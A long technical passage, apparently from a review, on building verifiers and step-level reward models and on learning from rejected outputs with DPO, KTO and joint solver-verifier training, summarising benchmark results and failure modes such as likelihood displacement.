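Both methods need far more generation than collecting the original outputs. For each GSM8K problem, Zihan Wang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions of about 4.5 steps and generated 32 continuations from each step, for as many as 4,600 continuations per problem. Suppose each of the 80,000 rollouts in the example has five equal steps, and a developer generates eight continuations from the end of each of the first four. That adds 2.56 million partial rollouts. They average half the length of a full one, so labelling would require 16 times as much generation as the original batch.

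Searching for the first wrong step takes fewer tests than checking every step. According to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), *OmegaPRM* starts by sampling continuations from a step near the middle of a failed solution. If some succeed, it looks for the error later in the solution, and if none do, it looks earlier. It repeats this until it finds the first error, which takes about four tests for a solution with eleven steps. It then labels the steps before the error as correct and the rest as incorrect.

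### What continuation labels measure

As in Qian and colleagues' experiment, continuations measure how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from a given point, not whether the last step was correct. If each continuation has a 10% chance of succeeding, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight succeeds and the hard label is 1. That chance is the same whether the step was wrong and the successes were lucky or the step was right and the problem was hard.

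Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, provide the strongest evidence against these labels. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions both by continuation and by asking a 72-billion-parameter model to judge each step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter step verifier on each set of labels, and a third on 264,000 solutions with human step labels. They tested all three on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions.

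| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The verifier trained on continuation labels scored worst on ProcessBench, despite the large dataset, because it did poorly on the harder problems. On GSM8K its F1 was 74.0, higher than with the judge's labels (60.9) or human labels (68.2). On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, it found the first error in only 12% of flawed solutions and wrongly flagged an error in almost half of the flawless ones. This pattern fits the explanation that a model often fails to finish hard problems even from a correct step.

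The order reverses in the best-of-8 test, which scores only final answers. A verifier that spots flawed reasoning may lose points there by rejecting a solution whose answer is right. But the differences in this column are small, and none of the three verifiers beat choosing the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2%, so these results give little reason to prefer any of the labels for best-of-N.

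Continuation labels also change how to combine the step scores into one. With human labels, developers often multiply the scores or take the lowest. But a verifier trained on continuations estimates the same final outcome at every step, so if it gives three successive steps 0.8, multiplying the scores gives a misleading 0.51. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for these verifiers. Zihan Wang and colleagues got their best results by pairing soft labels with the highest step score, while hard labels worked better with the lowest.

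Continuations can still be useful alongside a judge. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions for which both methods placed the first error at the same step, which left 40% of the data. Training on this subset gave results on ProcessBench that matched those from training on the judge's labels. A larger dataset filtered the same way produced a 7-billion-parameter verifier with an F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6%, higher than the accuracy from choosing the most common answer.

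Researchers have kept using the labels, but often try to reduce the noise in them. *StepWiser* (2025) uses labels from continuations to train a model to judge steps. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the noise mainly to the limitations of the model that completes the solutions, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adapts training to imperfect labels.

### Step scores without continuations

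A verifier trained only on labels for whole outputs can also score individual steps. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier did this by making a prediction after every token. A model trained with DPO can do it too. Its reward for a whole output is a log-ratio of probabilities, which is a sum over tokens, so each step has its own share of the reward. Neither method needs rollouts beyond the original batch.

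There is only weak evidence that step scores derived from whole-output labels are accurate. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested two released models that use this method, both called EurusPRM. Both had an F1 of about 31 on ProcessBench, similar to the released Math-Shepherd verifier's 31.5, but their best-of-8 accuracy was about 62%, below Math-Shepherd's 64.2%. A 72-billion-parameter reward model, applied to each solution cut off after every step, had a higher F1 on ProcessBench, at 38.9. The models differ in size, training data and starting weights, so the comparison can't show which method is best. The results suggest that whole-output labels can provide some information about steps without extra sampling, though far less than human labels.

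*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) uses the additional computation to check solutions. One 14-billion-parameter model generated eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A 32-billion-parameter model then checked each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer, and a majority vote decided the label of each step. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, the majority vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

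A verifier trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, against 63.9 with labels from a single check. Labels from a checker that could see the correct answer gave 66.4. The researchers explain that a checker that knows the answer tends to approve flawed steps when the final answer is right and reject sound ones when it is wrong. With a 14-billion-parameter checker, the vote still raised the score from 61.8 to 65.1, so the method doesn't depend on a checker larger than the policy.

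Step-by-step voting suits groups in which every output failed. It can label the correct steps in a rejected solution and doesn't depend on a possibly faulty answer key. But 16 written checks for each of 80,000 rollouts would mean 1.28 million checks, which may take as much compute as continuations do.

### How much data, and in what ratio?

The most detailed evidence on the size and balance of a verifier's training set comes from work on coding agents. SWE-RM, from Shum and colleagues, reads an agent's whole attempt at a software task, including the tool calls and the final patch, and answers yes or no to whether the attempt solved the task. It has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. The researchers collected over 400,000 attempts and kept about 100,000 usable ones. They removed tasks that no attempt had solved, because these failures are often caused by faulty tests or unclear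 descriptions.

An agent's attempt can be too long for a verifier to score. A verifier with a limit of 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the attempts, while one with a limit of 128,000 could score 99.5%. Raising the limit from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens increased best-of-32 accuracy from 67.4% to 74.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, the final verifier raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

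Shum and colleagues measured two other properties besides best-of-N accuracy. *AUC* is the probability that the verifier scores a random accepted output above a random rejected one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Calibration error* shows whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. The researchers sorted the outputs into ten bands by score and compared the average score in each band with the share of outputs that were actually accepted:

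$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{share accepted}_m - \text{average score}_m\,\big|$$

$n_m$ is the number of outputs in band $m$, and $n$ is the total number of outputs. If a verifier gives the outputs in a band an average score of 0.9 but only 60% of them are right, that band has an error of 0.3.

The training sets ranged from 500 to 100,000 examples. Verifiers trained on more than 20,000 examples generally kept improving as the number of candidates grew. Beyond 25,000 examples, more data did little for best-of-N, but it still helped verifiers separate good attempts from bad ones more clearly. Calibration error was 0.481 with 500 examples, about seven times as high as with 100,000. By these figures, a batch of 80,000 rollouts would be large enough, although the rollouts come in 10,000 groups, so the batch contains fewer than 80,000 distinct examples.

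They also kept the total fixed and varied the ratio of accepted to rejected outputs:

| Accepted : rejected | AUC (Flash / Max) | Calibration error (Flash / Max) | Best-of-32 accuracy (Flash / Max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 / 0.755 | 0.080 / 0.121 | 62.0% / 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 / 0.734 | 0.132 / 0.157 | 60.8% / 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 / 0.736 | 0.235 / 0.371 | 61.0% / 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 / 0.742 | 0.185 / 0.299 | 61.6% / 71.8% |
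| 1:8 | 0.778 / 0.738 | 0.349 / 0.541 | 60.2% / 70.6% |

Shum and colleagues chose 2:1, but the ratio hardly affects how well the verifier ranks outputs. The differences in best-of-32 accuracy are small and follow no clear trend. Calibration changes much more, partly because the verifier's scores reflect the share of accepted outputs in its training data. If that share is one in nine, the scores are too low for a policy that succeeds half the time.

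A developer can correct for this without retraining by converting each score to odds and multiplying by the ratio of the new odds of acceptance to the training odds. If training used 1:8 and half of the new outputs are correct, that ratio is 8, so a score of 0.2 goes from odds of 1:4 to 2:1, or a corrected score of 0.67. The correction doesn't change the ranking. The difference in odds can't explain the whole table, however, because Flash succeeded on about half of the tasks, yet training at 2:1 gave better calibration than training at 1:1. There seems to be little reason to discard outputs just to reach a particular ratio, as long as the developer checks calibration afterwards.

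### Why best-of-N accuracy isn't enough

Best-of-N accuracy depends only on the output at the top of the ranking. Suppose two verifiers rank the same eight outputs, three accepted (A) and five rejected (R):

| Ranking, from highest score to lowest | Best of 8 | Best of 4 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A R R R R R A A | correct | 50% | 0.33 |
| A A A R R R R R | correct | 93% | 1.00 |

Both verifiers choose a correct output from the eight, although the first puts most rejected outputs above most accepted ones. The best-of-4 column shows how often the top output would be correct if the system had drawn only four of the eight. Hosseini and colleagues calculate this exactly, without repeated random draws. The output in position $j$ of the ranking wins when the other $k-1$ outputs drawn all rank below it, so with $C$ as the set of positions that hold correct outputs,

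$$\text{accuracy with } k \text{ of } N \text{ outputs} = \sum_{j \in C} \binom{N-j}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

For the second verifier, the correct outputs are in positions 1, 2 and 3, which gives $(35 + 20 + 10)/70$, or 93%.

Shum and colleagues found a similar contrast. Two early verifiers, each trained on 20,000 examples, improved best-of-N accuracy by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Their AUCs differed by 0.095, and the first had about a third of the second's calibration error. When used as the reward in reinforcement learning, the first gave steady improvement, while the second made training unstable until it collapsed. The policy learns from the score of every output, so errors far below the top of the ranking also affect training.

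This shows that equal best-of-N gains don't guarantee equally good rewards, but not why the rewards differed. The better verifier was trained with a 2:1 ratio and several data sources, the other with a 1:4 ratio and one source, and they also differed in which models supplied the rollouts. The experiment also can't separate the effect of AUC from that of calibration, because the better verifier was ahead on both.

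Shum and colleagues also argue theoretically that a calibrated verifier gives the policy, on average, the same update as the true marks would, but this claim is too strong. A verifier that takes the shortcut described earlier and judges only the prompt's difficulty could score every output in the example batch at its prompt's pass rate of 0.05, 0.5 or 0.95. It would be perfectly calibrated, but all the outputs in a group would get the same score, so the policy would learn nothing under GRPO.

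The difficulty-only verifier also has an AUC of 0.88 when all the outputs are pooled, because most accepted outputs answer easy prompts and most rejected ones answer hard prompts. Within any single group, its AUC is 0.5. Shum and colleagues pooled the outputs from all 500 tasks, so their AUCs may partly measure how well a verifier separates easy tasks from hard ones. A developer should therefore compute AUC separately for each mixed group and average the results.

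The appropriate tests depend on the verifier's purpose:

- For best-of-N, measure accuracy at the largest N the system will use, since overrated outputs become more common as N grows. Compare it with a random choice and, where answers can match, with the most common answer.
- For reinforcement learning, check AUC within groups and calibration. A short training run is also worthwhile, because offline scores can mislead. Rahman and colleagues' verifier that wrote explanations scored lower on ProcessBench than the one that didn't (65.7 against 67.5), but it trained a better policy (47.4% against 44.1% average accuracy).
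- If the system accepts every output above a fixed score, calibration matters most, because the same score has to mean the same thing for every prompt.
- If the verifier will point out errors in reasoning, test it on steps that people have labelled.

All of these tests need labels that are more reliable than the training labels, because a verifier that has learned the checker's mistakes will look accurate on outputs that the same checker labeled.

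### Why to split the data by prompt

A fair test also needs prompts that the verifier hasn't seen. Suppose a developer shuffles the 80,000 example outputs and sets aside 20% for testing. Each test output has seven others in its group, and the chance that all seven are also in the test set is about 1 in 78,000, so the verifier has almost always trained on other answers to the same question. If it has learned that solutions to one problem are accepted when they end in 42, it can mark the test outputs correctly without evaluating the reasoning, but this won't help it on a new problem. Cobbe and colleagues' result with small training sets suggests that this can happen in practice, since they attribute the failure to verifiers that memorised answers.

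Each group should therefore go entirely into training or entirely into testing, along with any pairs, continuations or written checks made from it. It's also safer to keep together prompts that share an answer or most of their content, such as reworded versions of one problem or several tasks from the same code repository.

A generator's outputs can also be a misleading sample for the verifier if the generator has already trained on the same problems, because it will probably solve them more often, and make different mistakes, than it would on new ones. Zihan Wang and colleagues avoided this on GSM8K by fine-tuning the generator on 2,000 problems, training the verifier on 5,000 others, and testing on a third set. In rollouts from a reinforcement learning run, the earliest outputs for each prompt are the least affected.

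A developer also needs separate prompts for choosing between versions of the verifier and correcting its calibration, because using the test set for these decisions would inflate the final result. In the example, the developer could use 8,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for these decisions and 1,000 for the final test. The test set would contain 8,000 outputs, but only about 600 of its groups would be mixed, so detecting small differences in AUC within groups would require a larger test set.

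## How does a model learn from its own rejected outputs?

Preference training changes the policy using both its rejected and its accepted outputs. A verifier can pick the best of the policy's outputs, but the policy keeps making the same mistakes because training the verifier doesn't change it.

### What a DPO update does to each output

For a single pair, Rafailov and colleagues derive a gradient of the DPO loss equivalent to

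$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

where $m$ is the margin. Training moves against the gradient, so each update pushes the accepted output's log-probability up and the rejected output's down, with equal weight. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order and close to 0 when it already ranks it correctly by a wide margin. Without this factor, training could make the model's text degenerate.

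With $\beta = 0.1$, the numbers look like this:

| Change in log-probability, accepted | Change in log-probability, rejected | Margin | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| +5 | −15 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| −10 | −30 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| −15 | +5 | −2 | 0.88 | 2.13 |

DPO can lower its loss while making the policy less likely to write the accepted output, because the loss depends only on how much the accepted output's log-probability changes relative to the rejected output's. The loss can be 0.13 whether the accepted output's log-probability has risen by 5 or fallen by 10. A fall of 10 makes the whole output about 22,000 times less likely, although in a 200-token solution each token becomes only about 5% less likely on average.

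### One round of iterative preference learning

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, applied preference training to reasoning problems in repeated rounds. With Llama-2-70B-Chat and the GSM8K word problems, a round had five steps:

1. Sample 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems.
2. Mark each solution by comparing its final answer with the answer key.
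3. Make 10 pairs per problem by going through the accepted and rejected solutions in parallel, restarting whichever list runs out. The human-written solution counts as accepted, so a problem that the model never solves still gives pairs. A problem with no wrong solutions gives none.
4. Train on the resulting 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, with the model that wrote the solutions as the reference policy.
5. Sample new solutions from the trained model and start again.

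The loss adds an imitation term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|}$$

Here $|y^+|$ is the length of the accepted output in tokens, and $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 1, controls the strength of the added term.

Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the next three. The first round, which needs only one batch of rollouts, provided about two thirds of the total gain. Making twice as many pairs from that batch raised first-round accuracy only to 74.8%, so a second round with new solutions helped more than extra pairs from the old ones.

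Later rounds can run short of rejected outputs. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model no longer made mistakes on many training questions. The researchers made sampling more random in later rounds to get more wrong answers.

They also compared several ways of training on the first batch:

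| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Imitating accepted outputs | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with the imitation term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

The combined loss did best on all three, though on MATH it was only 0.9 points better than imitation alone. DPO alone was worse than imitation on both sets of mathematics problems. Imitating the accepted outputs before applying DPO didn't fix this (60.3% on GSM8K and 10.5% on MATH), so the imitation term seems to be needed during preference training.

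*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the combined loss is now a standard option in TRL, an open-source training library. Plain DPO is also still used. *OffSeeker* (2026) reports using it to train a research agent on about 21,000 pairs of the agent's own runs.

### When the accepted output becomes less likely too

Plain DPO probably did poorly on GSM8K because it lowered the probability of the accepted solutions. Pang and colleagues found that the log-probability of these solutions fell during training, even as the margin between accepted and rejected solutions grew. The log-probability rose when they added the imitation term.

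Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall *likelihood displacement*, since the lost probability has to go to other outputs. These can be outputs that nobody wanted. Suppose a model answers a question with "No" 60% of the time, "Never" 30% and "Yes" 10%. Each word's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its score, and training can change only one internal number. Raising that number by 1 lowers the score of "No" by 1, lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and raises the score of "Yes" by 1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises the number, because that widens the gap between their scores. After an increase of 1, the probabilities are 41% for "No", 8% for "Never" and 51% for "Yes". The DPO loss has improved, because "No" is now about five times as likely as "Never", up from twice, but the model's most common answer is now "Yes", the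 opposite of the preferred one.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely. The accepted output would always gain if training could adjust each output's score separately, but the same parameters produce both outputs, so lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers the probability of similar outputs, including the accepted one.

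*SGDPO* (2025) gives another explanation for part of the pattern. It shows that as training proceeds, the gradient with respect to the rejected output's probability ratio grows relative to the accepted output's, so the rejected output's probability changes faster. But the two gradients are equal in size when taken with respect to log-probability, so this alone doesn't explain why the accepted output's probability would fall.

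To predict which pairs cause the problem, Razin and colleagues use a similarity score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

$H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of the accepted and rejected outputs, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is their inner product. A higher score means the model represents the two outputs more similarly. The team trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The accepted outputs' log-probability fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in the sets with the lowest scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the fall, so comparing the texts directly may not reveal which pairs are likely to cause it.

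Outputs from a single policy are especially likely to be similar. In the paper's main experiment, two models each wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in a dataset, and the researchers used DPO to train each model to prefer refusals. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so the researchers used an existing preference model to choose between them. Training instead reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Same-type pairs (two refusals or two non-refusals) generally had higher similarity scores than mixed pairs, and training on only same-type pairs also lowered the refusal rate.

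Pairing an accepted output with a rejected one is therefore safer than ranking two accepted outputs against each other, though a correct solution and a wrong one can still share nearly all their text. Similarity can cause the same problem in data from several models, such as UltraFeedback, where training on high-scoring pairs also made accepted outputs less likely.

An added likelihood term counteracts the fall by raising the accepted output's likelihood however large the margin is. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a 200-token output, the term's push on the output's log-probability is 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial 0.05. DPO's push shrinks as the margin grows and becomes the weaker of the two at a margin of about 2.9. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) interprets the term as a constraint that keeps the accepted output's likelihood above a chosen level while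 DPO widens the margin.

Filtering removes the risky pairs before training. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length because a long rejected output tends to raise the score. This raised the refusal rate more than adding a likelihood term did, although both prevented the collapse. Filtering worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but not more. Keeping 15% would leave 10,800 of the 72,000 pairs in the example batch. However, every pair in that batch has one accepted and one rejected output, so a developer could probably keep more.

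Displacement is often harmless. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many chat models, which suggests that the lost probability often goes to outputs that are just as good. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihood of chosen responses dropped sharply on a test set as well as on the training data. A developer can catch the problem early by tracking accuracy and the log-probability of accepted outputs on held-out prompts, since the margin between accepted and rejected outputs can grow whether or not the accepted ones become less likely.

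### What rejected outputs add

Training only on accepted outputs doesn't show a policy which parts of its rejected outputs to avoid. The two share much of their wording and reasoning, so imitating the accepted ones can make the rejected ones more likely too. After Pang and colleagues trained a model on only the accepted solutions to GSM8K problems, the log-probabilities of the accepted and rejected solutions had both risen and were close together.

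In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new mathematics problems with solutions, then fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on increasing amounts of this data. They estimated that further training on a model's own accepted solutions improved it as much as doubling the number of synthetic problems would have, and that using its rejected solutions as well improved it as much as an eightfold increase.

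The eightfold figure corresponds to a modest drop in errors, because errors fell slowly as the data grew. According to the researchers' fitted curves, eight times the data reduces errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

The gain also depended on how the rejected solutions were used. Standard DPO on pairs of whole correct and incorrect solutions gave no improvement over the fine-tuned model. The method that worked generated continuations after each step of a wrong solution to find the first step where the policy's chance of success was lowest. It cut the solution off there and paired the shortened solution with a correct one. DPO then no longer lowers the probability of the text after the critical mistake, much of which may be sound reasoning from a wrong intermediate result. This method needs the same compute-heavy continuations as the step labels described in the section on verifiers.

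The failed continuations also help when accepted solutions contain wrong or irrelevant steps, which imitation teaches the policy to repeat. When Setlur and colleagues deliberately inserted such steps into accepted solutions, training on those solutions made the model worse than it was before training. Continuing from these steps usually leads to a wrong answer, which is evidence against the steps that checking only the accepted solution's final answer can't provide.

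Later work shows that a policy can improve from rejected outputs alone, under some conditions. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which only wrong outputs affected the updates. On problems like those in training, the resulting model did about as well as one trained on both correct and wrong outputs, and it did better on some other test sets. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that this works when the model is already strong in the subject. On logic tasks where the model was weak, training on correct outputs alone was consistently better.

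The difference can be explained by assuming that the probability removed from a wrong answer spreads over the remaining answers in proportion to their current probabilities. Eliminating a wrong answer with a probability of 20% would then raise a correct answer at 50% to 62.5%, but one at 2% to only 2.5%. A policy that rarely succeeds gains little from learning that one more answer is wrong, because most of the alternatives are wrong too. Real updates don't redistribute probability in such exact proportions, as displacement shows.

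Some researchers have returned to imitating failed solutions. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that including incorrect reasoning in fine-tuning data improved performance on kinds of problems that weren't in the training set. This may be consistent with the finding that imitating failed coding runs did harm, because a failed solution to a mathematics problem can contain many useful steps.

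The most useful wrong answers seem to be plausible ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write convincing but incorrect solutions, and cites a 2025 result by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors. Near misses are likely to resemble the accepted output, however, which makes displacement more likely under plain DPO. A developer who selects them therefore has more reason to include the likelihood term, or to cut the rejected solution off at its mistake.

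### Learning from single marks with KTO

Unlike DPO, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs, only a good or bad mark on each output. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on a psychological theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss for one output is

$$\ell(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is accepted} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is rejected} \end{cases} \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

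The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference policy. Computing it exactly would require new samples, so the method estimates it by pairing prompts in a training batch with outputs to other prompts, averaging $r$ over these pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. The loss decreases as $r$ rises above $z_0$ for an accepted output or falls below it for a rejected one.

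KTO also gives little weight to examples that strongly conflict with the policy's implicit rewards, whereas DPO gives them a large weight. DPO gives a pair with a margin of −5 a weight of 0.99. With $\lambda_D = 1$, KTO gives an accepted output with $\beta(r - z_0) = -5$ a weight of only 0.007, compared with 0.25 at zero. This limits the damage from wrong marks, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may also fail to learn from examples that are correct but difficult.

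The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for an imbalance between accepted and rejected outputs. The recommended setting makes $\lambda_D$ times the number of accepted outputs between 1 and 1.5 times as large as $\lambda_U$ times the number of rejected ones. If 10% of a batch of 80,000 rollouts pass and $\lambda_U$ is 1, this gives a $\lambda_D$ of 9 to 13.5. In one experiment, Llama-7B trained with KTO outperformed Llama-7B trained with DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the accepted outputs.

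They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and tested it on GSM8K. Accuracy was 39.0% before preference training, 40.0% with DPO and 53.5% with KTO. KTO still reached 50.0% with one output per prompt. The comparison is with plain DPO, which Pang and colleagues found weak on mathematics, so it doesn't show that KTO would beat DPO with an added likelihood term. In a test of chat responses, KTO with one output per prompt used 72% less data than DPO. Its win rate was 63.1% and DPO's was 60.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

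Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when outputs are already marked good or bad, especially if one mark is much more common, and DPO when preference data are clean and consistent. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual. For the example batch, KTO could use the 32,100 outputs in groups without contrast, but it is less certain that they would help, because the KTO experiments used chat datasets rather than problems the policy always fails. Lowering the probability of eight wrong answers doesn't give the policy a right one to learn from, and a group that the checker rejected entirely is more likely to contain incorrect marks. KTO is probably better suited to prompts that have a single output and are neither hopeless nor trivial, like many in a live product.

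### When fresh outputs matter

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested when training on fresh outputs makes a difference. In one task, the policy had to learn to write very short responses, which it rarely did at the start. Each update used 64 examples, but the researchers generated between 64 and 256 outputs at a time, so later updates on the larger batches used outputs from an earlier version of the policy. Fresher outputs led to faster progress. When the goal was a typical length, which the policy already produced often, freshness made little difference.

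The advantage of fresher outputs also appeared in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained to follow general instructions. Sampling new outputs and making rejected ones less likely each helped, and combining them helped more. A learned reward model scored the new outputs, so the improvement didn't require new human judgments.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found a less consistent picture. They trained three models with DPO for one or two rounds, using either responses from UltraFeedback or the model's own responses. The same preference model labelled both kinds, so the labelling standard didn't change. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

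| Responses used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 had already received extensive instruction training, and its own responses worked best throughout. Zephyr had only basic fine-tuning and improved most when it trained on UltraFeedback first and its own responses second. Phi-2, the smallest, did slightly better with UltraFeedback, but its scores differ too little to support a firm conclusion.

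Sun and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model learns in two stages. It first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality responses close to its own. This fits the Zephyr results well, but the datasets differ in more than variety. UltraFeedback's responses came from other models, and some of those models may have been better than Zephyr (see the section on using one model or several).

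The results seem to conflict with those of Tajwar and colleagues, who found fresh outputs most useful when good responses were unlikely at the start. Fresh outputs can help when good responses are rare but present, because a policy that occasionally writes a short response can learn to prefer it, sample again and find shorter ones. If none of the policy's responses are good, ranking them gives it little indication of what a good response looks like, and examples from elsewhere can help more.

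Fresh outputs are therefore most useful when the policy sometimes succeeds but still has to change a lot. A policy that already often produces the desired outputs loses little by learning from a stored batch. Generating and marking new outputs throughout training takes a lot of resources. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that takes fewer, in which the developer generates one batch from the current model just before training and mixes it with existing preference data.

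## Can a reinforcement learning run train its verifier at the same time?

A reinforcement learning run can train its verifier at the same time, using the marked answers that it would normally discard after each update. A fairly modest run, with 128 problems per step and eight answers to each, produces more than a million marked answers in 1,000 steps. Training the verifier on these answers as they appear takes no extra generation and keeps it up to date with the policy's mistakes, whereas a verifier trained once on a stored batch tends to lose accuracy as the policy changes. The drawback is that the policy and the verifier then learn from the same marks, including the wrong ones.

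### One model that solves and judges

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second network, called a value function, to predict the reward of an unfinished answer. This network can also serve as a verifier. GRPO and similar methods omit the value function to save memory and computation, so their runs end with a policy but no verifier.

Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, train the policy itself to be the verifier. Their method, $\text{RL}^V$, turns each marked solution into a yes-or-no question, as in the generative verifiers described earlier, and trains the model to give the word that matches the mark. Training maximises

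$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathcal{J}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y, q)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{J}_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, $q$ is the question, $c$ is the right word, and $\lambda$ sets how much judging counts relative to solving. Both terms contribute to every update. If a batch has more wrong solutions than right ones, the system repeats right ones until the numbers are equal, so it uses every solution. Using the scores as probabilities therefore requires the odds correction described earlier.

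At test time, the model writes many solutions and scores each by the probability it gives to "Yes". The researchers mostly used weighted voting, which adds up the scores of solutions with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Three solutions that score 0.4 each and agree on an answer therefore beat a single solution that scores 0.9.

The baseline model was trained with the same reinforcement learning method for the same length of time, but without the judging term. It answered the same yes-or-no question about its own solutions without being trained to do so. With 512 solutions per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with $\text{RL}^V$ was 4% more accurate than the baseline on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and needed up to 32 times less computation to reach the same accuracy. On graduate-level physics questions, which were not in the training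 data, the advantage was over 10%. The gain of over 20% on MATH from parallel sampling, given in the paper's abstract, presumably includes the benefit of drawing many solutions.

These results show that training a model to judge works better than just asking it to, but they don't show that the training has to happen during the run. Sareen and colleagues also trained a separate verifier on saved solutions from the same run, and it was about as accurate as $\text{RL}^V$. The advantage of $\text{RL}^V$ is that there is no second model to train, store or load. It also judged better than PPO's value function and better than extra output layers trained to predict the mark.

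Joint training can make the policy worse at solving problems. With GRPO, raising $\lambda$ increased the model's accuracy as a judge from about 50% (chance on the balanced test) to about 80%, but reduced its accuracy at solving problems in one attempt from about 54% to 35%. With leave-one-out PPO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, judging improved by a similar amount and problem-solving accuracy was highest at $\lambda = 1$. The researchers don't explain the difference, so a developer who uses GRPO should test several values of $\lambda$ before a long run.

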